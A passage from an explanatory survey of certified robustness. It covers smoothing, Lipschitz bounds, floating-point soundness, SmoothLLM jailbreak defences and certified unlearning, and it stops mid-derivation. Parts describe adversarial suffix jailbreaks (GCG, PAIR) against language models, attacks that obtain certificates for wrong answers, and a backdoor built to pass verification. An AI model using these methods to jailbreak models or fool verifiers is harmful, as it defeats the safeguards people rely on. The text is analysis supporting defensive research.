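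The intervals widen with every layer, so a deep network trained in the ordinary way rarely gets a useful certificate. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, note that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard, so a method that was fast for every network would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that have none known. Engineers therefore usually train networks to be easy to certify. Some bounds are tighter than intervals, but networks trained on them tend to do worse, apparently because the loss becomes harder to minimise. The best recent methods, including the one Melis and colleagues propose, mix an interval bound with training on attacked images. The mixture isn't a valid bound on the worst case, but it doesn't have to be, because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

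A Lipschitz certificate relies on a limit K on how much the score s can change per unit of distance. The sign of s can't flip within a distance of |s|/K. To find a K for the whole network, engineers multiply the limits of its layers. Each of the example's two layers can stretch a change by at most √2 in the ℓ2 norm, so K is 2 and the certified radius is 0.4/2 = 0.2. This radius happens to be exact, since the answer changes once x₂ falls by 0.2.

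In most networks, the product of the layers' limits greatly overestimates how much a change can grow, because consecutive layers seldom stretch the same change most. Ten layers with a limit of 2 each give a K of 1,024, even if no actual change grows nearly that much. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid this by using orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every change, so K stays at 1 regardless of the number of layers. They trained networks of up to two billion parameters this way.

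### Certified accuracy

A wrong prediction can also have a certificate, so researchers compare methods by certified accuracy at a radius r, the share of labelled test examples for which the classifier predicts the correct class with a certified radius of at least r. Abstentions count as failures.

In 2019 Cohen and colleagues reached 49 per cent at radius 0.5 on ImageNet, when no other certified method worked on images of that size. More recent figures are higher:

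| Certified accuracy on ImageNet (per cent) | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, smoothing | 49 | 37 | 19 |
| Sun and colleagues, smoothing with two noise levels | 60.6 | 48.0 | 17.0 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, smoothing with a denoiser | 74 | 64 | 40 |
| Hu and colleagues, Lipschitz | not given | 22.4 | not given |

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) report the highest figures in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They trained the classifier on images where the denoiser had made large errors. They tested only 100 images, so the 64 per cent could easily be nine points too high or too low. A change of length 1.0, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, alters each colour value by about two thirds of a grey level.

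Sun and colleagues also tested smoothing with a single noise level of σ = 0.5. It did better than their own method at the two smaller radii, scoring 64.4 and 52.4 per cent, but scored zero at radius 2.0. No input could have been certified at that radius, because with 10,000 noisy copies at this noise level, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 1.6.

The Lipschitz figure of 22.4 per cent has no failure probability attached, but it is far below the smoothing results at the same radius. Hu and colleagues trained a separate model that reached 41.2 per cent at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14.

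Certified accuracy is an average over a test set. When the hospital certifies a new X-ray, it learns the radius but not whether the diagnosis is correct, because nobody has labelled the image yet. It can expect the published certified accuracy only if its patients resemble those in the test set. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) states an assumption of this kind. Its method classifies embeddings by their distance from ellipsoids fitted to each class, and an explicit formula gives the radius. The formula holds for any data, given a limit on how much the embedding model can amplify a change in the input. The paper's theorem about certified accuracy, however, requires the embeddings to be close to a mixture of normal distributions, and its guarantee weakens as they depart from it.

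Certified accuracy can differ greatly even between closely matched test sets. Khilji and colleagues ran the same smoothed classifier, without the filter, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of images that researchers collected to match the original. At radius 0.5, certified accuracy was 39.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 24.0 per cent on CIFAR-10.1, although the theorem applied equally to both.

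## Does a certificate make a deployed model secure?

When the hospital certifies a new X-ray, the software reports an answer and a radius, such as "no pneumothorax, 1.91". Cullen and colleagues argue that this is not enough to make a model secure, because the answer may be wrong and somebody may have altered the image before it reached the hospital. They also warn that people may read more into the word "guaranteed" than the theorem supports.

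### The missing label

Researchers can overlook the risk of a certified wrong answer because they work with labelled images. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), for example, defines the robustness radius as the distance from an image to the nearest input that the model misclassifies, so an image that is already misclassified has a radius of zero. Nobody can apply this definition to a new, unlabelled X-ray. The hospital's software instead computes the distance to the nearest input that changes the model's answer, so it can report a radius of 1.91 for an X-ray in which it has missed a collapsed lung.

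The extreme case is Cullen and colleagues' constant classifier, which labels every X-ray "no pneumothorax" (no collapsed lung). Smoothing it would give every image the largest certified radius that the number of votes allows. If nine in ten patients had no pneumothorax, its certified accuracy would be 90 per cent at every radius up to that limit, far above the best ImageNet results.

Many papers measure progress in randomized smoothing by average certified radius, the mean radius over a test set with wrong predictions counted as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proves that a classifier that always names the same class can reach any average, however large, given enough votes on noisy copies of each image. In the paper's example, two classes are equally common and σ is 1. The constant classifier is wrong half the time.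 Another classifier names the correct class on 90 per cent of the noisy copies of every image, so its majority vote is almost always right. With enough votes, the constant classifier still gets the higher average.

| Noisy copies per image | Average radius, constant classifier | Average radius, 90 per cent classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

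The constant classifier stays ahead beyond 200 copies. The radius grows very steeply as a vote approaches unanimity, so a few near-perfect votes can outweigh many failures in the average. Sun and colleagues looked at ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that trained or designed their own models and claimed the best results to date, and seven based that claim on average radius alone. The training methods that Sun and colleagues tested raised the average partly by doing worse on hard images than plain training with noise. A face recognition system trained this way could score well and still fail consistently on some people's faces.

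### Altered images with strong certificates

An attacker can also obtain a certificate for a wrong answer. In 2020, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, reported that images altered in ways people would hardly notice could receive both a wrong label and a large radius. These are the mean radii they found under randomized smoothing:

| Noise level σ | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, altered | ImageNet, original | ImageNet, altered |
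|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the altered images looked more secure than the originals because their certified radii were larger at every noise level. On ImageNet, their radii were larger only at the lowest noise level, and only slightly. At higher levels, a small radius could have served as a weak sign that an image had been altered.

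A follow-up six years later makes that sign less reliable. In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defenses with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026) altered ImageNet photographs that three smoothing systems had classified correctly. In one example, the original had a certified radius of 0.40, and the altered version, at a distance of 4 from it, received the wrong label and a radius of 1.23. The most resistant of the three systems removes noise with a diffusion model before classifying. At the lower of two noise levels, between 30 and 100 per cent of attempts against it still caused a misclassification, depending on how large a change the researchers allowed.

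Both certificates in that example are correct. The original image's certificate covers every image within 0.40 of it, and the altered image's certificate covers every image within 1.23. Regions with different answers can't overlap, because an image in the overlap would have two answers. The two photographs therefore had to be at least 1.63 apart, and they were. Ghiasi et al. and Vo et al. write that their attacks leave the certificates valid, and they warn against treating a large radius as a sign that the label is right.

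The same geometry gives the hospital modest protection if it acts automatically only on answers with a radius of at least 1 and sends the rest to a radiologist. An attacker then has to move an image by at least 1 plus the radius of the original to get a wrong answer through. This rules out the smallest alterations, but it also sends more genuine images to the radiologist, and the remaining alterations may still be invisible.

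Publishing the certificates may also help an attacker. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that an attack with access to certificates produced the smallest successful alteration 74 per cent more often than comparable attacks, and that its median alteration was more than 10 per cent smaller. They advise operators to keep certificates and vote shares confidential. Confidentiality can help a hospital that keeps its model on its own server, though the hospital then can't show the radius to the people it wanted to reassure. It does little for a model with published weights, because anyone can download the model and compute the certificates.

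### A radius in one norm and an attack in another

A certificate uses one norm, but attackers can make changes that are small by some other measure. Cullen and colleagues give a theorem showing that a certificate in one norm always implies a certificate in another, though the radius may shrink by a factor that depends on the number of entries in the input. For an input with d entries, an ℓ2 radius of r becomes an ℓ∞ radius of r/√d, because the certificate has to cover the case where every entry changes by ε, which is an ℓ2 change of ε√d.

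*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) limits attacks on CIFAR-10 images to changing each colour value by at most 8 grey levels out of 255. Those images have 3,072 values, so the largest such change has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. Smoothing gives a certificate of 1.91 for 100,000 unanimous votes at σ = 0.5, which covers all of these attacks. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so the same limit allows a change with a length of about 12.2, more than six times what the certificate covers. To reach 12.2 with 100,000 unanimous votes, the hospital would need σ = 3.2. Few classifiers could recognise anything under that much noise, because its standard deviation is over three times the range from black to white.

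Some harmless-looking changes are large in all of these norms. If the left half of a picture is black and the right half is white, moving the boundary by one pixel changes 672 values from one end of the range to the other. The ℓ2 length of that change is about 26, and its ℓ∞ length is 1, the largest possible. A viewer would hardly notice the change, but no useful certificate in either norm would cover it.

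### Settings that certify and settings that defend

*Randomized Smoothing Under Attack* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) tested whether the settings that maximise the certified radius also make attacks hardest, as they would if certified robustness tracked practical security. The test used 200 ImageNet photographs. Attackers saw only the returned label and could submit up to 2,000 queries per image.

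The successful alterations were at least 30 times as large as the certified radii, so smoothing did much better against these attackers than its certificates guaranteed. A certificate gives a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that changes the model's answer, and a successful attack gives an upper bound.

But the best settings for defence differed from those for certification. Certifying a large radius requires a lot of noise and many noisy copies. Maho and colleagues found that more noise reduced accuracy without making the attacks much harder. A standard network with σ = 0.15 and a network retrained on noisy images with σ = 0.25 were equally accurate and equally hard to attack, although the retrained one had larger certificates. Using fewer copies made the attacks less effective, because with fewer votes the answers near a class boundary vary at random, which makes the boundary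 harder for attackers to locate.

To get that benefit, the hospital would have to accept a smaller certified radius. A hundred unanimous votes certify a radius of only 1.5σ, compared with 3.8σ for 100,000. The benefit might also disappear against an attacker who has the model's weights and can estimate the boundary without querying the hospital's system. These results show that ranking systems by certified radius can give a different order from ranking them by resistance to a particular attack, but they don't show that small votes are secure in general.

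More recent work finds weak spots in systems with good overall scores. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) inserted a small number of test cases, called canaries, into the training data and compared their certified radii with those of ordinary examples. When canaries made up 1 per cent of the data, their mean radius under smoothing was 0.061, compared with 0.449 for the rest. With CROWN-IBP, a method that trains networks to have tight interval bounds, the mean radius was 0.0090 for canaries and 0.0459 for the rest, and about 4.6 per cent of the canaries had a radius of zero. Overall robust accuracy changed only modestly in both cases.

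The audit found no attack that succeeded within a positive certified radius. The certificates also exposed the weak spots, since each of those examples had a small radius or none. A hospital can get this information from the radius of each X-ray, but not from the vendor's average alone.

### What a certificate can still establish

A defender of certification can reply that a partial guarantee is much better than none, since it rules out every attack within its radius and norm, including those nobody has tried. All the altered images described above had to lie outside the certified radius of the original, because the certificate guarantees that the model's prediction stays the same within it.

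This reply is correct, and in some deployments it is enough. Suppose a hospital knows that any change to an image between the scanner and the classifier was smaller than ε. If the received image has a certified radius greater than ε, the original lies within that radius, so the hospital knows without seeing the original that the classifier would have given it the same answer.

The guarantee depends on knowing ε, the maximum size of the change to the input. An attacker need not stay within a limit, but many physical and digital processes change inputs by a bounded amount. For example, storing an image with 256 grey levels moves each value by at most half a level. For an image with 150,528 values, the total change has an ℓ2 length of at most about 0.76, so a certificate of 1.91 proves that rounding did not affect the answer.

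Sensor noise works similarly. If the noise in each value is independent and has a standard deviation of one grey level, its length is about 1.52. Because an image has so many values, this length hardly varies between images, so a certificate of 1.91 covers it almost every time. At two grey levels, the length would be about 3.04 and the certificate would no longer apply. The model's answer would probably stay the same, because random noise rarely points in the most damaging direction, but the hospital couldn't use the certificate to prove it.

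Against a known disturbance, the certificate works as its users expect, except that it doesn't show that the diagnosis is correct. Against a deliberate attacker, it works this way only if something else limits how much the attacker can change. Setting such a limit is even harder for a developer who wants to protect a language model.

### SmoothLLM and the k-unstable assumption

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give a response its developer trained it not to give. The smoothing theorem for images doesn't carry over directly to prompts. As *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out, text consists of discrete tokens, so there is no obvious way to add Gaussian noise to a word.

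Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SMOOTHLLM*, replaced the Gaussian noise with random changes to characters. Their defence, SmoothLLM, works in four steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and change a fixed percentage of the characters in each copy at random.
2. Run the language model on every copy.
3. Use an automatic judge to decide which responses are harmful.
4. Take a majority vote and return one of the responses on the winning side. A tie counts as harmless.

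Their theorem concerns attacks that add a string of characters, called a suffix, to a harmful request. It assumes that the suffix is k-unstable, which means that the attack fails if at least k of the suffix's characters change and succeeds if fewer do. The chance that the defence works then follows by counting. Let the prompt have n characters, of which s belong to the suffix, and let the defence change c characters in each copy. If we ignore the chance that a random replacement matches the original character, the probability that a single copy is harmless is

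$$\alpha=\binom{n}{c}^{-1}\sum_{i\ge k}\binom{s}{i}\binom{n-s}{c-i}$$

This is the probability that at least k of the c changes fall within the suffix. The attack gets through only if more than half the copies are harmful, so the defence works with probability

$$1-\sum_{j>N/2}\binom{N}{j}(1-\alpha)^{j}\,\alpha^{N-j}$$

Suppose a prompt has 240 characters, including a 100-character adversarial suffix, and the defence changes 24 characters in each of ten copies. On average, ten of the changes in each copy fall in the suffix. Let k be the number of suffix changes needed to stop the attack, and α the probability that a given copy stops it. If k is 6, α is 0.978, and the attack gets past the defence about twice in 100 million attempts. If k is 15, α is only 0.025, and the defence works about twice in a million attempts.

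So the certificate can range from near certainty to almost nothing, depending on k, a number that describes the attack. For an X-ray, the hospital measures the vote share on the image itself, and the theorem restricts only the size of the alteration. A developer who uses SmoothLLM's certificate, however, has to know k for suffixes that nobody has written yet, and an attacker has a strong incentive to look for one with a large k. The certificate also assumes that the automatic judge's verdicts are correct.

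Robey and colleagues call the assumption "simplifying" and introduce it to help choose N, the number of prompt copies, and the percentage of characters to change. They also tested the defence, SmoothLLM, directly. Without it, GCG, an attack that adds a suffix to the prompt, succeeded 98 per cent of the time on the language model Vicuna and 51 per cent on Llama 2. With more than six copies and random character replacement, SmoothLLM brought both figures below 1 per cent. Against PAIR, an attack that relies on the meaning of the prompt, it only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. These measurements are good evidence about the attacks they tried, and they don't depend on the theorem.

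### Replacing the assumption with a measured rate

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether attacks really stop working after k changes. They took 500 harmful requests and measured how often GCG and PAIR succeeded on Llama 2 and Vicuna, in versions with 7 billion parameters, as more characters changed. Success fell off gradually and levelled out above zero. They conclude that the k-unstable assumption rarely holds in practice. For GCG on Llama 2 with random replacement, the success rate after k changes was approximately

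$$0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013$$

According to this curve, about 1.3 per cent of attacks succeed no matter how many characters change, so no value of k makes the original assumption true for every attack.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra propose a weaker condition. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if, once at least k of its characters have changed, the attack succeeds with probability at most ε. The certificate is the same, except that α is now at least (1 − ε) times its old value. In their case study, an organisation wants the defence to work at least 95 per cent of the time and accepts ε = 0.05. The fitted curve falls below 0.05 at k = 5.49, so the organisation sets k to 6. Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest using ten copies.

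With the prompt length and number of changes from the earlier example, α is now at least 0.929. Ten copies give a certified success rate of about 99.998 per cent, but two would already give 99.5 per cent because a tie counts as harmless.

The result depends on how the defence changes the prompt. If it replaces one continuous block of characters, the fitted curve is 0.165e^(−0.1121k) + 0.0427, which does not fall below 0.05 until k reaches 28. A defence that changes 24 characters could not meet that condition, so the organisation would have to change more of the prompt or accept a larger ε.

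A more basic problem is that the definition sets a limit ε for each suffix, but the curve shows an average over many prompts. Suppose 95 per cent of suffixes always fail after six changes and the other 5 per cent always survive. The measured success rate is 5 per cent, so the organisation sets ε to 0.05 and calculates a protection rate of 99.998 per cent. The defence actually stops only 95 per cent of attacks, because the resistant suffixes get through every time. Taking more copies doesn't help, because voting averages out the random changes to a single prompt but not the differences between prompts. An attacker who finds a resistant suffix can keep reusing it.

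Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that their fitted numbers may not apply to other models and attacks, and they advise organisations to remeasure the curve for their own threat model. They assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence during a query. PAIR was more resistant than GCG to changes in individual characters, so a certificate against PAIR would need a larger k or a larger ε.

Formally, a bound fitted to known attacks is still a guarantee that if the suffix is (k, ε)-unstable, the defence works with at least the stated probability. But past data cannot establish that future attacks will meet this condition, because attackers choose their methods after seeing the defence. The hospital's estimate of a vote share is also statistical, but the hospital generates the noise itself and so knows its distribution, whereas nobody knows the distribution of future jailbreaks. In practice,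 the SmoothLLM figure is a forecast that holds if future attacks resemble those in the sample. It can still help an organisation choose the number of copies or compare two settings.

Newer work has the same difficulty. In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) alter each copy of the prompt and then repair it, for instance by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing it, so that the model receives normal text. For a vote of ten copies to be 95 per cent reliable, their theorem requires each altered copy to make the attack fail about 89 per cent of the time. They call this bound tight, but an exact calculation with the formula for the vote gives about 70 per cent.

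Either figure is a requirement the attack must meet. To derive how much of the prompt to change, Lin and colleagues also assume that the attack's failure rate rises by at least a constant L for each unit of change. They call L a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can rise and doesn't ensure that it rises at all. The derivation therefore needs a separate assumption that altering the prompt weakens the attack at some minimum rate.

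Developers can certify a language-model defence without assuming that attacks are fragile. Lin and colleagues mention an older method, erase-and-check, which guarantees that an attack up to a certain strength cannot make a filter pass a harmful prompt as safe. In the simplest case, the attacker can only add text to the end of the prompt. The defence deletes one token from the end, then two, and so on up to a limit, and runs a safety filter on every version. If the attacker added fewer tokens than the limit, one version is the original request, so the defence catches the attack whenever the filter would have caught that request. A developer can measure how often the filter catches harmful requests. However, the method has to check many versions and, according to Lin and colleagues, tends to refuse harmless prompts.

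Even this guarantee ensures only that the verdict stays the same, and sometimes the verdict should change. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a harmful request followed by the words "Do not answer this". A person might reasonably consider the whole prompt harmless, but a defence with a large enough certified radius would still have to treat it as harmful. For text, a larger radius can therefore make the defence wrong more often.

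## Does the proof hold for the program that runs?

Robustness proofs usually treat a network as a function of exact real numbers. A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits and rounds the result of almost every operation, so it evaluates a slightly different function. The differences are usually tiny, but a proof about the exact function doesn't automatically cover the rounded one.

### A sum that depends on its order

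Computers store most real numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. The 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2^53, about nine quadrillion, but just above that only every second one. Under the usual rule, the computer rounds each result to the nearest number it can represent, and a tie goes to the one whose last binary digit is zero. The order of a sum then matters:

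$$(2^{53}-2^{53})+1=1,\qquad (2^{53}+1)-2^{53}=0$$

In the second sum, 2^53 + 1 lies halfway between 2^53 and 2^53 + 2. The tie rule rounds it down to 2^53, so the 1 disappears. A computer that always rounded up would get 2.

A neuron adds up hundreds or thousands of products. Graphics processors split the sum among parallel units, and the order of the additions depends on the chip, the software library and sometimes the timing of the run. The same weights and X-ray can therefore give slightly different scores on different machines.

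### Theoretical and practical soundness

A verifier is sound if everything it declares about a network is true, but researchers have to decide which version of the network that means. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, argue that it should be the version computers run, with the additions done in any order. For each input, a deployed network then has a set of outputs that its hardware and software might produce. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output of exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they always contain the whole set.

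Interval bound propagation can be sound in theory but not in practice. Careful programmers round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the bounds contain the exact result. Suppose the verifier evaluates the sum above as (2^53 − 2^53) + 1. Nothing needs rounding, so both bounds are 1, which is correct for exact arithmetic. But a machine that computes (2^53 + 1) − 2^53 outputs 0, outside the bounds. If the verifier had used the machine's order, it would have placed 2^53 + 1 between 2^53 and 2^53 + 2, and the final result between 0 and 2. With outward rounding, the bounds contain the deployed result if the verifier performs the same operations in the same order and precision as the machine, but not in general.

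A dishonest supplier could exploit this. Since the sum is 1 on some machines and 0 on others, a network containing a similar sum can behave well in the verified model and on most hardware, but badly in one environment. Tests on other machines would not reveal the problem.

### Errors in the verifier and mismatched precision

Zombori and colleagues attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier, which is supposed to find either a proof or a counterexample. MIPVerify turns the network into an optimisation problem and passes it to a solver that uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers. The researchers built a small network in which a very large number cancels out and leaves a small signal. The network computed the signal correctly, but the solver lost it to rounding. They tried 8,500 versions with each of three solvers, and MIPVerify wrongly reported every time that no input could change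 the answer.

Zombori and colleagues also showed how to add such a network to a digit classifier as a backdoor. The classifier would pass verification as before, but an attacker could control its behaviour by brightening one corner pixel. MIPVerify's result was wrong even for the exact network, so this was a failure of theoretical soundness. They suggest changing the weights very slightly before use, which disrupts the cancellation, but they expect other numerical attacks to be possible.

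Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked ordinary trained networks without changing their weights. The solver in the verifier MIPVerify used 64-bit arithmetic, while PyTorch ran the networks in 32-bit. Jia and Rinard dimmed each of 64 images until MIPVerify would only just certify it, then searched within the certified distance for an altered image that the running program classified differently.

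Jia and Rinard repeated this for five ways of computing the same network and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. They succeeded on 32 of the 64 images with the Winograd algorithm, which is faster but has larger rounding errors, and on between 8 and 18 with each of the other four methods. Whether a certificate is true depends on how the network is computed as well as on its weights, so they ask the makers of sound verifiers to state which ways of running the network their results cover.

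The dimmed images were unusual because they lay at the edge of what MIPVerify would certify. CROWN, a verifier with looser bounds, certified 29 of the 32 original handwritten digits but none of the dimmed versions. The looser bounds acted as an accidental safety margin, but Jia and Rinard fooled CROWN too once they could design the network themselves.

### Rounding in randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works because the noisy copies of similar images overlap, meaning that many copies of one image could equally have come from the other. Voráček and Hein (2022) show in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* that this overlap can almost vanish on a computer. Because of rounding, adding noise to a pixel value can produce only certain results, which depend on the original value. They estimate that for a typical small colour image, there is another image, differing by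 at most two grey levels in each value, that could have produced at most about one in five million of the first image's noisy copies.

A classifier can therefore base its answer on the rounding pattern instead of the picture. In the paper's simplest example, the input is a single number, and the base classifier checks whether a noisy value could have come from 210/255. All 100,000 noisy copies of 210/255 pass, but only 46 per cent of the copies of 0 do. With σ = 0.5, the standard calculation gives 210/255 a certified radius of 1.9, the same as for the hospital's unanimous X-ray, yet the answer is different at 0, which is only 0.82 away.

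They also built an image classifier that labelled all 1,000 test images correctly, each with a certified radius of 3, although every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a company that knew an inspector's test images could fake its results this way, much as carmakers programmed engines to recognise emissions tests.

Their repair draws each noisy pixel directly as a whole grey level, using exactly calculated probabilities. This is equivalent to adding ideal noise and rounding to the nearest level. The rounding becomes part of the base classifier, so the smoothing theorem still applies. In the single-number example, the repaired procedure correctly certifies a radius of only 0.6.

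The cost depends on how the operator generates the noise:

| Seconds per image | CIFAR-10, 100,000 copies | ImageNet, 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 9.82 | 8.65 |
| Repaired, all images processed together | 9.87 | 8.67 |
| Repaired, stored noise reloaded for each image | 10.47 | 12.36 |
| Repaired, new noise for each image | 31.70 | 129 |

The version that needs the least computation doesn't suit a hospital whose patients arrive one at a time, but the hospital could store the noise and reload it for each patient. Each certificate would still have at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, though one unlucky set of noise could affect many patients' certificates. The hospital would also have to keep the noise secret, because the 0.1 per cent limit doesn't apply to an image that an attacker has chosen to exploit that noise.

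For ordinary classifiers, the repair hardly changes the certificates. In the main CIFAR-10 comparison, certified accuracy never differed by more than 0.4 percentage points. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) had reported successful attacks on up to 21 per cent of certified images for an ordinary smoothed classifier. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this and suspect that the attacks succeeded by chance. The attack tried 1,000 candidates per image and counted any simple majority of noisy votes as a changed answer. The success rate fell from 21 to 5 per cent when Jin and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies instead of 100 at the same noise level. This fits the chance explanation, because using more copies reduces sampling error but not rounding error.

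### How much does rounding matter if nobody cheats?

Some violations are real but too small to help an attacker in practice. Jin and colleagues attacked linear classifiers that tell two handwritten digits apart. One image had a certified radius of 333.6087764918925, but the classifier gave a different answer for an altered version at a distance of 333.6087764918924, just inside that radius. For one pair of digits, such attacks worked on 23 per cent of images. The distances also contained rounding errors, and when the researchers allowed for those, the highest rate for any pair was 0.16 per cent.

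The best evidence on deeper networks comes from *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026), which tested a Lipschitz certifier that is formally proved correct. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, but the networks it certifies run in 32-bit floating point. False certificates existed at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search around the certified test images found none for three normally trained networks. The search could have missed some, but most images passed the check by a margin far larger than the rounding errors could be.

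Murray then altered the weights so that a large constant entered one layer and cancelled out in the next. In exact arithmetic this makes almost no difference, so the certifier issued nearly the same certificates. In 32-bit arithmetic, the large constant caused rounding errors that remained after it cancelled. The altered digit classifier was 98.33 per cent accurate, down from 98.40. At the usual radii, Murray found false certificates for 24 test images with that network, and for 204 and 370 with the other two.

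Voráček and Hein had expected rounding errors in Lipschitz networks to stay very small, because such networks barely amplify small changes. Murray's results support this for normally trained networks. But a network's Lipschitz constant doesn't depend on the constants the network adds, so it doesn't limit the rounding errors those additions cause.

A hospital that trains its own classifier and runs it in 32 bits therefore has more reason to worry about certified wrong answers, or attacks outside the certified norm, than about rounding. If it buys the network from a supplier it has no reason to trust, it can't rely on a certificate that ignores rounding. Lower precision also increases the risk. Murray found false certificates at radii of up to 0.009 in 16-bit arithmetic.

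### Safety margins

Jin and colleagues show that subtracting a small fixed amount from every certified radius is not enough in general to prevent attacks that exploit rounding errors. These errors grow with the size of the numbers and the number of operations, and the researchers could construct linear classifiers that remained open to attack even after subtracting 0.1. The margin has to be calculated for each network. When they used outward-rounded intervals to calculate it for random linear classifiers, none of their attacks succeeded.

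Murray calculates such a margin for deeper networks. In the earlier two-neuron example, a score of 0.4 and a Lipschitz limit of 2 gave a radius of 0.4/2 = 0.2. If rounding can shift the score by at most 0.001 at any input, the shift could occur at both the original input and the altered one, so the radius becomes (0.4 − 0.002)/2 = 0.199. If rounding could shift the score by 0.2, the radius would be zero.

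Murray's bound on the rounding error holds for additions in any order, so within its assumptions the method is practically sound. It certified none of the known counterexamples, and nothing at all at the usual radii on the three manipulated networks. Its cost on normal networks varied:

| Test inputs certified (per cent) | Ignoring rounding | With Murray's bound | With added 64-bit measurements |
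|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.7 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.7 | 82.2 | 83.0 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes (characters) | 86.2 | 85.0 | 85.7 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes (characters) | 77.8 | 74.1 | 76.2 |
| HIGGS (particle collisions) | 82.9 | 76.8 | 81.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 46.1 | 18.9 | 33.0 |

The rounding bound grows with the length of the input vector. For CIFAR-10 this length is about 207 times the certified radius, compared with 35 times for the 62-class EMNIST network, which has the same architecture. The last column uses a 64-bit run of the network on each input to tighten the bound. The method certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, so it can't be used for the many systems that run at that precision.

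The method covers fully connected networks that compute their sums directly. Jia and Rinard point out that a shortcut such as Winograd would invalidate bounds of this kind or require a new analysis. A proof assistant, software that checks every step of a proof, has checked Murray's theorems, but the certifier is a separate Python program without a formal proof.

### Changing the arithmetic or the place of verification

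An exact verifier would not solve the problem on its own, because the deployed network would still round. Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that runs networks exactly. Fixed-point arithmetic stores every number as a whole multiple of one small unit, so sums are exact in any order unless they grow too large to store. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and activations to coarse grids and rounding each result back to the grid, so that the verifier and the device compute the same function. The developer then has to train and certify a coarser network, and they note that researchers have studied robust training for such networks much less.

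The hospital could instead keep its network and verify it for one fixed combination of chip, library, precision and order of operations. Interval bounds calculated in that order would cover the deployed result, but they would have to be recalculated if a software update changed the order.

Smoothing requires less information about the machine, because its theorem covers any base classifier. If the hospital uses the repaired noise and runs the vote on the deployed system, the certificate covers the function the system computes, including its rounding errors. But if the hospital certifies on a central server and classifies X-rays on a different chip in the clinic, the two machines may compute different base classifiers, and the certificate applies only to the one on the server.

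## What does certified unlearning prove?

A patient may ask a hospital to delete an X-ray that it used to train its pneumothorax classifier. Certified unlearning limits how well anyone inspecting the updated weights can tell whether the hospital deleted the X-ray or never had it.

### What ε allows

The guarantee compares two random procedures. One trains on all the records and then deletes the patient's. The other trains without that record from the start. They are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every set S of possible models,

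$$P[\text{train, then delete}\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,P[\text{train without the record}\in S]+\delta$$

and the same holds with the two procedures swapped. In the definition that Guo and colleagues gave, this has to be true for every dataset and every record in it.

Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the hospital deleted the X-ray or never had it. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, inspecting the weights can multiply the odds by at most e, or about 2.72, so the observer can become at most 73 per cent sure. An observer who starts at 1 per cent can reach only 2.7 per cent. Starting from even odds, the limit is 52.5 per cent when ε is 0.1 and 99.995 per cent when ε is 10, so the second guarantee offers almost no protection. δ allows a small extra probability on top, and Guo and colleagues set it to 0.0001.

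An unlearning procedure needs random noise to hide any remaining difference from the retrained weights, because even a small difference can reveal that the patient was in the training data. Suppose one input of a linear model records an implant that only this patient has. Retraining without the patient, with a penalty on large weights, gives that input a weight of exactly zero. A deletion that leaves a weight of 0.001 therefore reveals that the patient's data was used.

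### One Newton step

The simplest model is a single number w that minimises half the sum of squared distances to the data. For the values 1, 2, 3 and 10, that number is their mean, 4. Now delete the 10. At w = 4, the gradient (slope) of the remaining loss is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, and its second derivative is 3. Newton's method divides the first by the second and subtracts:

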